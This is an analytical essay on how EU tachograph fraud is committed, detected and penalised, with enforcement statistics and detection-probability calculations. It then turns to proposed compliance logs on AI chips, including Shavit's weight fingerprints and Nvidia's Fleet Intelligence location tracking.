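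Two drivers who share a truck can cheat without borrowing a card. In a case from Upper Austria, police allege that a driver took out his card when his driving time ran out, stayed in the truck as a passenger, then put the card back and entered the journey as rest. If he had left the card in the second slot, the vehicle unit would have logged "availability" while the truck was moving. Krone's *Truck Driver Also Posed as His Own Passenger* reports 58 alleged violations between 10 September and 5 November. Under the old 28-day rule, a roadside check would have covered only the second half of that period.

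Some employers encourage card misuse because they expect a small penalty. A British driver who used her husband's card in 2024 told an inquiry that he had pressed her to drive longer because their haulage business was struggling. Someone had told her that the likely fine was little more than £200, according to UKNIP's *HGV YouTuber banned for four months after admitting 19 tachograph offences*. The regulator banned her from driving heavy goods vehicles for four months. It also revoked the company's licence and disqualified the company and its director indefinitely, which is a much stronger deterrent than the fine she expected.

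Other penalties are easier for a company to absorb. An Austrian court agreed to drop charges of falsifying evidence and data against a driver who had used a colleague's card for three and a half hours instead of taking his rest. In return, the court required €2,500, which his employer had offered to pay, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Hinterhältiger Trick*.

### Workshops that depend on the hauliers they certify

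A workshop is supposed to find evidence against the haulier who brings it business. A fitter who ignores a manipulation device, enters a false calibration or pairs the vehicle unit with a rigged sensor can do more damage than a driver with a borrowed card. The Joint Research Centre estimated that around 30% of analogue workshops had a history of fraud, and countries tried to exclude these when they chose workshops for the digital tachograph.

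This selection didn't remove the conflict of interest. The European Commission noted in 2011 that a workshop could develop a close commercial relationship with a haulier after it was approved. Some hauliers had their own workshops and calibrated their own trucks, a problem that seemed especially serious in Germany. Anderson described the same arrangement in 1998, when authorities trusted some large companies to act as their own fitters while small ones had to go elsewhere.

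Audits rarely catch a dishonest workshop, probably because it can keep its papers in order and behave well while the auditor is there. The Commission considered it more effective for an inspector to arrive straight after a calibration and ask for a second one. Dutch authorities did this at random, calling the nearest inspector for an immediate check. The truck's tyres and settings haven't changed, so an honest workshop should get nearly the same result twice. If a fitter had entered the wrong number of pulses per kilometre, the second measurement would expose the error. This method tests the calibration itself, but it can't catch a device that someone installs the next day.

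The EU recognised the role of workshops in tachograph security in the preamble to its 2014 regulation, but it relied on occasional unannounced audits and did not make the Dutch method compulsory. The Commission had also considered forbidding hauliers to calibrate their own vehicles. Lawmakers instead required each country to take "appropriate measures" against conflicts of interest, and additional ones where the risk is serious, so how strict the rule is depends on the country.

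An authority that withdraws a workshop's approval must also withdraw its cards. A later amendment requires authorities to publish lists of approved workshops and the cards they hold, which could help an inspector notice a calibration by a workshop that has lost its approval. But someone who loses approval may return under another name. In Britain, mechanics need a criminal records check to get a workshop card, but *Monitoring and Metering* describes owners of crooked firms who set up new ones and hide behind nominee directors.

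The satellite clock check in smart tachographs makes it harder for a fitter to hide records by winding the clock back, but it doesn't stop a fitter from overlooking a hidden switch.

### Seals

A workshop can defeat a physical seal without leaving obvious damage. On the electronic tachographs of the 1990s, unscrewing the motion sensor from the gearbox by about two millimetres stopped the pulses. A wire with a lead seal was supposed to break if anyone unscrewed the sensor. Anderson reported that drivers or companies bribed fitters to wrap the wire anticlockwise, so that it loosened instead of breaking. Prosecutors had trouble proving which fitter was responsible, because the seals belonged to the workshop as a whole. Steam cleaning also destroyed seals, which gave drivers an innocent explanation for a missing one.

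Anderson called for a European effort to develop better seals, but the Joint Research Centre still found easily forged ones on sale 12 years later. Some inspectors didn't know that certain new devices needed no seal, so people sealed them anyway to avoid fines. This made it even harder for officers to tell proper seals from improvised ones.

The European Commission proposed asking the European standards bodies to develop a standard for seals. The 2014 regulation also requires countries to send the Commission a register of the special marks that workshops use, which other countries can consult. Smart tachographs store seal identifiers during calibration. Together, these records make forgery harder, because a fake seal has to match them as well as look convincing. They don't reveal tampering when a corrupt fitter has put a genuine seal on the sensor. An inspector would have to find the tampering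 or notice that the sensor data doesn't match the satellite data.

### Ciphers that aged faster than trucks

Encryption can weaken while the equipment that uses it still works, because computers get faster and researchers find better ways to break ciphers. The EU adopted the digital tachograph's technical rules in 2002. By 2010, the Joint Research Centre had found that some of the security mechanisms the rules required were weaker than the level then demanded for a high-security certificate. Manufacturers had to use these mechanisms even though they could eventually prevent new products from getting the certificate they needed. The law included no procedure for replacing ciphers as they aged.

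The European Commission warned that these weaknesses might in future let people manipulate downloaded files and the data on driver cards. Anyone who worked out a device's private key could change an hour of driving to rest and sign the file again, and an inspector's software would accept it. The Commission did not report any fraud of this kind, and at the time borrowing a card was much easier than working out a key.

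A leaked key would have the same effect as a broken cipher, and the damage would depend on whose key it was. A forger could use the key from one driver's card to falsify that driver's records, or a national authority's signing key to certify tachographs that didn't exist. The master key for pairing sensors still has some of the danger that Anderson saw in shared secrets. Every workshop card has to work with many tachographs, so the cards must all hold the same part of that key, although a thief would also need the part in the vehicle unit.

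The Commission proposed a ten-year timetable for updating the encryption requirements so that manufacturers could plan ahead. The smart tachograph then replaced the older algorithms, RSA and triple DES, with elliptic-curve cryptography and AES, which offer more security with shorter keys or faster computation. But the change didn't update trucks already on the road, and those working abroad could keep tachographs with the older ciphers until the end of 2024, 22 years after the EU adopted the original rules.

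Cards are easier to renew because they expire sooner, and since 2020 authorities have been able to make drivers replace a card early if the technical specifications require it. But Anderson estimated in 1998 that each replacement of the cards for Europe's seven million drivers would cost about 70 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro). He advised designers to assume that tamper resistance would eventually fail, and to give the tachograph a slot for a larger card so that it could be upgraded without replacing the whole vehicle unit.

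A vehicle unit may stay in use for as long as three successive driver cards. If its cipher failed with years of service left, every new record the unit signed would be open to forgery until someone replaced the unit or its keys. Old files are much less of a concern, because companies soon no longer have to keep them.

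## How much is checked, found and missed

Published rates of tachograph offences in the EU range from well under 1% to 30%, partly because they measure different things. Authorities may report the share of working days they check (one working day is one day of one driver's record), the number of offences they find per 100 working days checked, or the share of inspected trucks in which they find a manipulated tachograph. None of these gives the true prevalence of manipulation, which is the share of all trucks with a manipulated tachograph, whether or not inspectors find it.

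National statistics that the European Commission published for 2021 and 2022 give the first three quantities, or something close to them:

| Quantity | EU figure |
| --- | --- |
| Working days checked | 4.7% |
| Offences per 100 working days checked | 2.11 at the roadside, 3.81 at companies |
| Misuse or manipulation offences per 100 vehicles stopped | About 2.4 |
| True prevalence of manipulation | Unknown |

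### How many working days inspectors check

EU law requires each member state to check at least 3% of the days worked by drivers covered by the driving-time rules. According to the European Commission, authorities checked 111.7 million working days in 2021 and 2022, 3% more than in the previous two years. They stopped 3.56 million vehicles, 13% fewer, but visited 84,128 companies, 44% more. Six countries missed the minimum: Malta (0.5%), Ireland (0.7%), Hungary (1.5%), Cyprus and Slovenia (both 2.4%) and Lithuania (2.7%).

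The Commission's totals show that inspectors checked 39.3 million of the 111.7 million days at companies, or 35%. Yet the Commission reports a split of 47% at companies and 53% at the roadside. The 47% is the simple average of the 27 national percentages, which gives Malta, with 1,232 days checked, as much weight as Germany, with 20.4 million. The law requires at least half of the checked days to come from company visits, so the simple average makes the EU look much closer to that target than it was. Only eight countries met the requirements for both company and roadside checks.

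The 4.7% is also a simple average, but in this case weighting each country by its total working days changes it only slightly, to about 5%. This assumes that Denmark and Ireland entered their required minimums in thousands, as their figures suggest.

Some of the national figures look unreliable. Greece reported checking 2,659,000 working days for 10,636 drivers at companies, which is exactly 250 days each. Its authorities probably multiplied the number of drivers by a typical working year instead of counting the days. Romania's coverage of 21.3% was by far the highest in the EU, but the number of days it reported checking and the required minimum it reported imply 38%. Nine countries, including Spain, recorded no smart tachographs in the vehicles they stopped, although new trucks had needed one since June 2019. Small differences between countries or years therefore mean little.

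### Officers and equipment

Outside Italy, the number of officers taking part in checks fell from 54,679 to about 42,000. The total rose to 60,040 because it included 18,038 officers that Italy reported for 2021 and 2022, while the earlier total left Italy out.

Even with Italy included, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the sets of equipment for reading them fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. The European Commission described this as a continuing decline in enforcement capacity. France accounts for most of the fall in trained officers, from about 5,500 to 1,310. France might have changed how it counts them, but it also checked 45% fewer working days, so some of the decline was probably real.

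The equipment figures are harder to interpret. Romania reported having no reading devices, yet claimed to have checked 22.3 million working days, more than any other country. Its inspectors also told the European Commission that they had enough equipment.

Officers' training may matter more than their number. The European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), the impact assessment that preceded the current tachograph regulation, summarises a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers study of enforcement. In Britain, 258 officers carried out most of the roadside and company checks, while France used 3,500 officers and Germany 5,937. The study credited the British officers' training and equipment. Elsewhere, initial training on digital tachographs ranged from five hours in Estonia to 100 in Slovakia, and several authorities didn't teach officers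 to identify tachograph fraud. An officer without that training could examine falsified records for a day and count the day as checked, with no offence found.

### What offence rates measure

Inspectors found about 3.03 million offences in 2021 and 2022, or 2.7 for every 100 working days checked, up from 2.1 in the previous two years. Offences are easier to count than manipulated trucks, but the rate depends heavily on which country is counting. It ranged from 0.08 in Latvia and 0.18 in Romania to 9.57 in Poland, 11.80 in the Netherlands and 12.40 in Cyprus. Differences in driver behaviour are unlikely to explain the roughly 150-fold gap between Latvia and Cyprus.

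Slovenia's figures show how the count of days checked can distort the offence rate. Its roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 offences per 100 days in a single reporting period. But it reported only 36,826 days for 21,367 drivers, fewer than two days each, when the EU average was 19. Slovenian officers may have counted only the days they looked at closely, or the country may have changed its method. At 19 days per driver, the same number of offences would have given a rate of about 4 per 100 days.

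The European Commission concluded that company checks are more efficient than roadside checks because they found more offences per 100 days checked. Poland and the Netherlands produced most of this difference, accounting for 13% of the days checked at companies but 61% of the offences found there. In the other 25 countries, company checks found about 1.7 offences per 100 days, fewer than the 2.0 or so found at the roadside.

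Reports of particular offences were just as concentrated. Of the offences found at companies, Poland reported 87% of those involving driving-time records, and the Netherlands 89% of those involving manipulation. The Dutch total was 156,173, an average of 87 for each company visited. A company that used one hidden switch every night for three months might well appear in the statistics as dozens of offences, so the total doesn't show how many devices inspectors found.

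The offence rate also can't include violations that don't show up in the record. For example, German authorities say drivers often log unloading as rest.

### Why manipulation rates vary so much

Officers at roadside checks recorded 87,233 cases of tachograph misuse or manipulation in 2021 and 2022, about 2.4 for every 100 vehicles stopped. This category includes both tampering with magnets or hidden switches and simpler offences such as using another driver's card, and one vehicle may account for several cases.

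Authorities seem to apply the category differently, even in neighbouring countries. Portugal recorded about 13 cases per 100 vehicles and Spain fewer than 0.1, although both mostly stopped domestic vehicles. Differences in how officers select trucks, what they look for and which offences they put in this category are a more likely explanation for the 150-fold gap than more cheating by Portuguese drivers.

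Some national checks have found much higher rates. German checks in 2015 found 5,533 manipulated tachographs among about 22,000 trucks, or 25%. Targeted British checks in 2010 found manipulation in 30% of non-UK trucks. Dutch inspectors have put their rate at 5% to 30%, rising as they learn to recognise a manipulation method and falling when a new one appears.

These figures can't be applied to all trucks, because officers look for vehicles that seem suspicious. A British officer who stops a foreign truck because its journey looks implausible should find fraud more often than one who stops trucks at random. The German sample was probably selective too. Its 22,000 vehicles would be a small part of a normal year's checks, since German officers stopped about 713,000 vehicles in 2021 and 2022. In those two years they recorded fewer than three cases of misuse or manipulation per 100 vehicles stopped,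 about a tenth of the 2015 rate. Fraud could have fallen since 2015, but a difference in how officers chose vehicles would be enough to explain the gap.

Selection pushes the rate up, while missed devices push it down. Suppose that a region has 10,000 trucks and that 500 of them, or 5%, have a manipulated tachograph. Officers inspect 1,000 trucks in each of three ways:

| | Random selection | Targeted selection, familiar device | Targeted selection, new device |
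| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated trucks among the 1,000 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of these that officers detect | 50% | 90% | 15% |
| Manipulated trucks found | 25 | 270 | 45 |
| Published rate | 2.5% | 27% | 4.5% |

The true prevalence of cheating is 5% in every column. The results of the two targeted checks span almost the whole Dutch range, even though the number of drivers who cheat stays the same. A falling rate could therefore mean that drivers have stopped cheating or have bought devices that are harder to detect. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as mismatches with toll records, to tell which.

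The EU figures also don't break offences down by type of tachograph. Smart tachographs were introduced partly to make fraud harder, but the figures can't show whether manipulation is rarer in them than in older ones.

### The Commission's estimate for the whole fleet

In 2011, the European Commission tried to estimate how many vehicles were breaking the driving-time or tachograph rules at any time. It began with figures from Euro Contrôle Route, the association of inspection bodies, which implied that about 9% of inspected vehicles were in breach. In roughly a quarter of those, the breach concerned the tachograph.

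The Commission then assumed that inspected vehicles were twice as likely to be in breach as the whole fleet, which reduced the 9% to about 5%. For tachograph offences alone, the same step would have reduced just over 2% to about 1%, but the Commission assumed 2% because inspectors miss many of these offences. Both corrections are in a sensible direction, but the Commission had no measurement of how large either should be.

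The vehicle counts are also wrong. The Commission's document puts the number of vehicles with tachographs at about six million, so 5% would be 300,000 and 2% would be 120,000, but it gives 180,000 and 45,000. Those counts imply fleets of 3.6 million and 2.25 million respectively, so no single fleet size would make both correct.

The Commission recognised that officers may pick suspicious trucks, but argued that this was balanced because the bias is known and the law requires checks not to discriminate. However, knowing that a figure is too high doesn't show by how much. A ban on discrimination doesn't make selection random either, since an officer may treat all nationalities alike and still stop only trucks with damaged seals.

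Other figures in the same document show that the Commission had little evidence. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found about 300,000 offences concerning recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, and the Commission concluded that tachographs were being misused or manipulated in 3% of the trucks. These offences can include equipment that is simply faulty, which accounted for half of those found at the roadside in 2021 and 2022. Two associations of police and inspectors told the Commission informally that British authorities detected fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their roadside checks. Local evidence from Denmark suggested that up to 40% of drivers broke the driving-time or tachograph rules.

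### Twenty falsified days

A driver deciding whether to cheat would care less about how common cheating is than about the chance that an inspector will check the falsified days. Suppose a driver falsifies 20 working days in a row and inspectors check 4.7% of all working days.

If inspectors picked each day separately and at random, they would have a 95.3% chance of missing any one falsified day and about a 38% chance (0.953²⁰) of missing all 20. They would therefore have about a 62% chance of examining at least one.

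An officer who stops a truck reads a block of consecutive days, which averaged about 19 per driver at the roadside in 2021 and 2022. To cover 4.7% of days in blocks of 19, officers need to check a driver on 0.25% of working days (4.7% divided by 19), or about one in 400. A check will include a falsified day if it happens during the 20 days or in the next 18 working days, when the block still includes the last falsified day. The chance of at least one check in that 38-day window is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)³⁸, or about 9%.

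| Share of working days checked | Chance if inspectors picked days separately | Chance if they read blocks of 19 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (Ireland) | 13% | 1% |
| 3% (legal minimum) | 46% | 6% |
| 4.7% (EU average) | 62% | 9% |
| 8.4% (Portugal) | 83% | 15% |

Reading records in blocks lowers the chance of catching this driver because most of the effort goes into drivers the officer has already stopped. An officer who stops this driver in the middle of the 20 days will see many falsified days at once, which makes the fraud easier to recognise. But if the driver isn't stopped in that window, roadside checks won't catch the fraud.

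The calculation assumes that checks fall at random, that this driver is as likely to be checked as any other, and that nobody warns him. A driver for a company with a bad record should face more checks, and one who takes side roads around known checkpoints should face fewer. The national rows are only illustrative, because trucks cross borders and 36% of the vehicles stopped at the roadside were foreign. The example also treats all checks as roadside checks. Company checks cover a longer period, about 68 days per driver, and accounting for this lowers the EU figure from 9% to about 8%.

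The 56-day rule, which took effect after these statistics, should help. If officers make as many stops as before but read twice as many days at each, the window grows from 38 days to 57, and a driver's chance of being caught rises from 9% to about 13%. The share of working days checked would double, so the official coverage figure would rise proportionally more than the chance of being caught.

Persistent cheating is riskier. A driver who falsified all 230 working days in a year would have about a 46% chance of an inspector examining at least one of them. A company with ten such drivers would almost certainly have at least one falsified day examined.

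Officers can also miss fraud in the records they examine, because a magnet or hidden switch can make a falsified day look legal. If they recognised only half of such cases, the chance of being caught over 20 days would be about 4.5% instead of 9%.

### Penalties

A small chance of being caught can still deter people if the penalty is large enough. The European Commission's 2011 assessment found that fines for the most serious infringements ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. If 20 falsified days have a 9% chance of being examined, and examination always detects the falsification, a single €5,000 fine has an expected cost of about €450, or €22 a day. The expected cost of the Maltese fine is about 26 cents a day. Staff made up 30–40% of a haulier's operating costs, so an employer could easily gain more than that from a few extra hours of driving.

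National penalties still varied widely a decade later. The European Commission gives these examples for 2021 and 2022:

| Country | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Denmark | 500 to 6,000 kroner per infringement for drivers, 1,000 to 12,000 for companies |
| Estonia | Up to €400 for damaging a tachograph or failing to use the required one |
| Netherlands | €100 to €10,375, depending on seriousness |
| Lithuania | Two to five times the previous fines from 2022, with use of another driver's card treated as seriously as manipulation |

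Tachograph fraud may have worse consequences than a fine. EU rules class it among the most serious infringements, and a haulier can lose the "good repute" it needs to stay in business. Officers may also immobilise the truck, although in 2011 only 15 member states explicitly allowed this. Seven provided for imprisonment in serious cases.

Courts used these powers unevenly in the criminal cases from 2026. A Danish court imprisoned the banned driver who had used a man's card, while an Austrian court accepted a payment to drop the charges against a driver who had used a colleague's card. These cases can't be used to estimate how often courts imprison drivers for tachograph fraud, because newspapers are more likely to report unusual sentences.

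Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2021 weakened some penalties. In March, the court held that a driver who can't produce tachograph records for several of the previous 28 days has committed one infringement and may receive only one penalty. A driver who wants to hide two incriminating days therefore risks no additional penalty of this kind by withholding records for ten. In September, the court ruled that a country could not punish a tachograph offence committed in another member state. A Dutch officer who found clear evidence that a driver had manipulated the tachograph in Belgium the day before could not fine him for it. The Dutch authorities complained to the Commission about this limit, and lawmakers removed it in 2024.

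Penalties also have to reach the people who profit from violations. A customer may demand a delivery time that no driver could legally meet. In 2011, only a few countries had penalties for customers, freight forwarders and tour operators who made such demands, and none applied them. In some countries, a driver who followed the company's instructions could face a criminal penalty, but the company could not.

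### Whether checks change behaviour

National authorities generally believe that checks and penalties work. Some told the European Commission that more frequent checks taught employers and drivers the rules and corrected their behaviour. Italy reported that some companies had adopted better systems for downloading and checking their tachograph data. Bulgaria confirmed that higher penalties had deterred offences and made roads safer.

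These are opinions from the bodies that carry out the checks, and the Commission's report includes no comparison that would test them. Bulgaria's figures don't show the improvement. Inspectors there found 0.1 offences per 100 working days in 2019 and 2020 and 0.2 in 2021 and 2022, so the starting rate was too low for a fall to be visible.

Comparing countries doesn't show whether frequent checks deter offences either. Romania and Bulgaria checked far more than the minimum and found few offences, which is consistent with deterrence. But Austria checked the same share of days as Bulgaria, 7.7%, and found 37 times as many offences per day. A low offence rate could mean that drivers obey the rules or that officers read the records hastily. A country might also check more because its offence rate is high.

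A convincing study would have to vary the number of checks independently of how much drivers cheat. An authority could choose half of its regions by lottery, double the checks there for a year and compare compliance there with compliance in the other regions. It would have to measure compliance on a separate random sample of trucks in every region, because extra checks change which trucks officers inspect and so make the ordinary offence rate unsuitable for the comparison.

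### What random inspections would add

A random sample would remove the bias from choosing suspicious trucks. If inspectors picked 1,000 trucks by lottery, examined each thoroughly and found manipulation in 50, they could estimate that between about 3.5% and 6.5% of trucks had manipulation that such an examination can detect. One thousand trucks is about 0.03% of the number that officers stopped in 2021 and 2022.

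Officers miss well-hidden devices in ordinary roadside checks, so the examination would probably have to include a workshop inspection of each truck and a comparison with toll or fuel records. That would delay many honest drivers, so the authority might have to compensate them. The sample would also need careful design, because stopping every thousandth vehicle at a checkpoint would over-represent trucks that drive more and so pass it more often.

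Even a perfect sample would miss devices that nobody knows how to find. Authorities could measure how often officers miss known types of device by sending trucks fitted with them through normal checks. If officers found half of them, a detection rate of 5% in a random sample would suggest that about 10% of trucks had devices of that kind. The estimate would still exclude any new method until someone discovered it.

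Random checks would also show how well targeting works, because they would provide the comparison group that Bulgaria's checks with radio antennas lacked. If random checks found manipulation in 3% of trucks and targeted checks by the same officers found it in 15%, targeted checks would be five times as likely to find it. Companies with a good official record would know that they might still be inspected, which matters if some have that record only because nobody has examined them closely.

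EU statistics will soon include some of the missing information. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* introduces a new reporting form for 2027 and 2028. Countries will have to report how many checks they made because of a company's risk rating, and how many "clean checks" found no offence. Current statistics don't show whether 100 offences came from 100 trucks or from five. With the number of clean checks, readers can work out what share of checks found at least one offence.

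The form doesn't require a random sample, though. Checks that the risk rating did not trigger may still depend on an officer's suspicion, a radio warning or a tip from a competitor. The form also combines misuse and manipulation in one category and doesn't link offences to the type of tachograph. Readers of the EU totals therefore still won't be able to tell how many trucks had a magnet or hidden switch, or whether the newest tachographs have made these less common.

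## What a compliance log on an AI chip would record

A tachograph can detect that a truck is moving with only a sensor on the gearbox. It is harder to detect what an AI chip is doing, because the same circuits can train a new model, answer a customer's question or simulate the climate. A compliance log would therefore have to combine several measurements, and an inspector would need information from the chip's owner to interpret them. No AI chip on sale appears to keep such a log for outside inspectors, but researchers have described how one could, and today's chips already contain some of the necessary parts.

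### From measurement to signed entry

The log would begin with meters that count what the chip does. O’Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a meter could track:

| What the meter counts | What it indicates |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of the arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models |
| Data moved to and from memory | Use of a model's weights, intermediate results and training data |
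| Data exchanged with other chips | Training or running a model that is spread over many chips |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the owner is using the hardware |

Modern chips already track many of the quantities a compliance log would record. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, may be the best single choice because they are fairly easy to count, relatively hard to falsify and a reasonable guide to the number of operations in a training run. But the clock can also tick while the chip waits for data, so a second measure, such as power draw, would help. An inspector would have reason to question a chip that recorded few operations but drew full power all month.

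The log would also have to identify the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, because altered firmware could write false readings. With *secure boot*, a chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and starts only if the signature is valid. The chip can also compute a *hash* of the firmware, a short string that changes if the firmware is altered, and add it to the log.

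Links to other chips matter because training the largest models requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. Without a record of these links, an owner could show an inspector the logs of 2,000 chips and leave out another 8,000 that worked on the same model. But a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, so an inspector would have to reconstruct the cluster from many separate logs.

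The chip would need memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. O'Gara and colleagues' list of useful components also includes a clock, a secure power source and a counter that can only go up. If the counter numbered each entry, a deleted entry would leave a gap in the numbering. The chip would sign its entries with a private key that the owner can't read, much as a tachograph's vehicle unit signs the data downloaded from it.

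An inspector could check the log's signature, then compare the entries with a register of chip owners, a list of approved firmware and the owner's account of what the chips were doing. The owner's account is the hardest to check, because a count of operations does not show which model they produced.

### Shavit's fingerprints of model weights

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offered a solution in the first detailed proposal for such a log. An AI model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that training gradually adjusts. A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of them. Shavit proposed using the weights themselves as evidence of the training that produced them:

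1. At a random moment, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its part of the weights to the owner's storage.
2. It computes a hash of those weights, which serves as their fingerprint.
3. It saves the fingerprint in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to.
4. The owner keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
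5. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, reads the fingerprints and looks for physical tampering.
6. The owner produces the weights that match each fingerprint and shows that the transcript leads to them.

The chip has to copy its weights at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. The copies also have to be rare, since one paused chip may hold up all the others in the run. In his calculations, Shavit assumed each chip would save one fingerprint every ten days on average.

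Storing the fingerprint on the chip makes this a form of inspection on demand, which would work in a data centre with no outside connection. Shavit also described a version in which the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming. That would combine routine reporting with some blocking, because a chip that couldn't reach the server would stop. Even with local storage, the owner would have to declare the fingerprints and a hash of each transcript. The inspections would show whether those declarations were complete.

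An inspector doesn't need to see the model or its training data. The owner would load the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would check that the transcript matched the hashes, test whether the training had followed the rules and release only the results.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the cluster would repeat only selected segments. For each segment, it would start from a saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data and check that the result was close to the next saved copy. The check can't require an exact match, because small hardware variations make even identical runs diverge.

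This test is the weakest part of the proposal. Researchers had developed it for a different purpose, to prove who had trained a model, and others had already found ways to fool it. Shavit needed a stronger version, because the chip's owner knows the true transcript and might spend more on forging another than the original run cost. He left that problem open, but suggested having the chip log a hash of the planned data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the chip will later record. This doesn't suit training in which the model generates some of its own data during the run.

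Inspectors could examine a random sample of an owner's chips instead of all of them. If a fraction *q* of the chips hold a fingerprint that would reveal a violation, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of these chips is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The fraction *q* is the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a fingerprint at a relevant time. With *f* fingerprints a day over *t* days, that chance is 1 − e^(−*ft*).

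Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year of an owner's 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Detecting a run the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which used about a thirtieth as much computing, would take 24,300 inspections a year. For a future world stock of ten million faster chips, he estimated that detecting the larger run would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

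These numbers depend on inspectors knowing which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit proposed tracking each chip from the factory and recording every resale in an international directory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, which would make chips easier to count at the factory. But owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also found no reliable way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, so he accepted that owners would have to exempt some chips from logging.

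### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later proposals cover more than fingerprints, and several would restrict what a chip can do. Of those in O'Gara and colleagues' report, "compute accounting" is the closest to a log. A chip would sign its meter readings to show how much computing a training run used. They present this as a way to support rules such as the EU's AI Act, which ties reporting to a computing threshold. The signed readings could also stay on the chip until an inspector asked for them.

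Some proposals would limit the number of chips that can work together in a cluster. In a "fixed set", chips would exchange data at high speed only within a group chosen in advance. With an adjustable cap, each chip would check the identity of the others and refuse to connect to more than an authorised number. Under "offline licensing", a chip would do a set amount of work and then slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Such a chip would need a reliable meter and protected memory, so it would already have much of what a log requires.

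*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general system, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Its companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), described the system's main parts, a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, and considered both building it into new chips and retrofitting existing ones. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the system could compare a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. It could also block connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Petrie had earlier discussed controlling the number of connected chips by encrypting the links between them, so that a chip without the right key could not read the others' data.

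A log could also sit outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident network taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Inspectors could then have part of the work repeated and compare the results with the samples. Tapping each chip would be very difficult, because its connections carry terabytes a second, some use proprietary technology, and manufacturers package the memory with the chip. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss all traffic between chips in the same server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device" that would similarly capture a cluster's traffic for later checking.

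| Proposal | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Shavit's weight fingerprints | Record; report if the chip sends them to a server |
| Compute accounting | Report, or record if the readings stay on the chip |
| Fixed sets, connection caps and offline licences | Block |
| Location checks | Report; block if the chip stops working in a forbidden place |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Record, report or block, depending on the rule |
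| Network taps and the gateway device | Record, outside the chip |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours another form of blocking, which would limit the data that can flow in and out of a small group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange with other groups the much larger updates needed to train a model. The paper considers this one of the more promising ways to show that a data centre is not training a large model, partly because checking by repeating the work requires computers that both sides trust.

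### What manufacturers already offer

Secure boot is common on personal computers, and recent AI chips also support *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. Some offer *confidential computing*, which protects data while the chip is using it. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has dedicated circuits that encrypt data moving between it and the server's main processor. The industry built these features mainly to protect customers from thieves and dishonest cloud providers, whereas a compliance log would have to protect the record from the customer.

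Manufacturers have also sold chips that block some uses. Nvidia used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on processors customers already own. These examples show that a company can control a chip after selling it, although neither product had to produce evidence for an outside inspector.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a monitoring system for AI chips in use. According to Nvidia, the owner installs a read-only program on each server, which sends data on power, temperature, utilisation and errors to Nvidia's cloud service almost in real time. The program can't change the server's settings. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also obtains signed evidence of the chip's identity and firmware, which Nvidia compares with expected values daily or on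 demand.

Fleet Intelligence reports routinely to the manufacturer and the chip's owner. Some of its data, such as how busy each chip was, would also be useful in a compliance log. But Nvidia mentions signatures only for the identity and firmware evidence, and that evidence doesn't show what the owner's programs computed.

The system can also estimate where a chip is. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that it measures the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives over fibre within ten milliseconds of the server's request can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area, but internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, which makes the estimate less precise. The method is reportedly about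 as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address. It might show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Germany, but it would have trouble telling apart two neighbouring data centres on either side of a border.

Nvidia first offered the software as an opt-in service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they were outside the United States. The system covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia collects the record continuously, and officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls, would inspect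 it on demand to see the chips' identities and locations.

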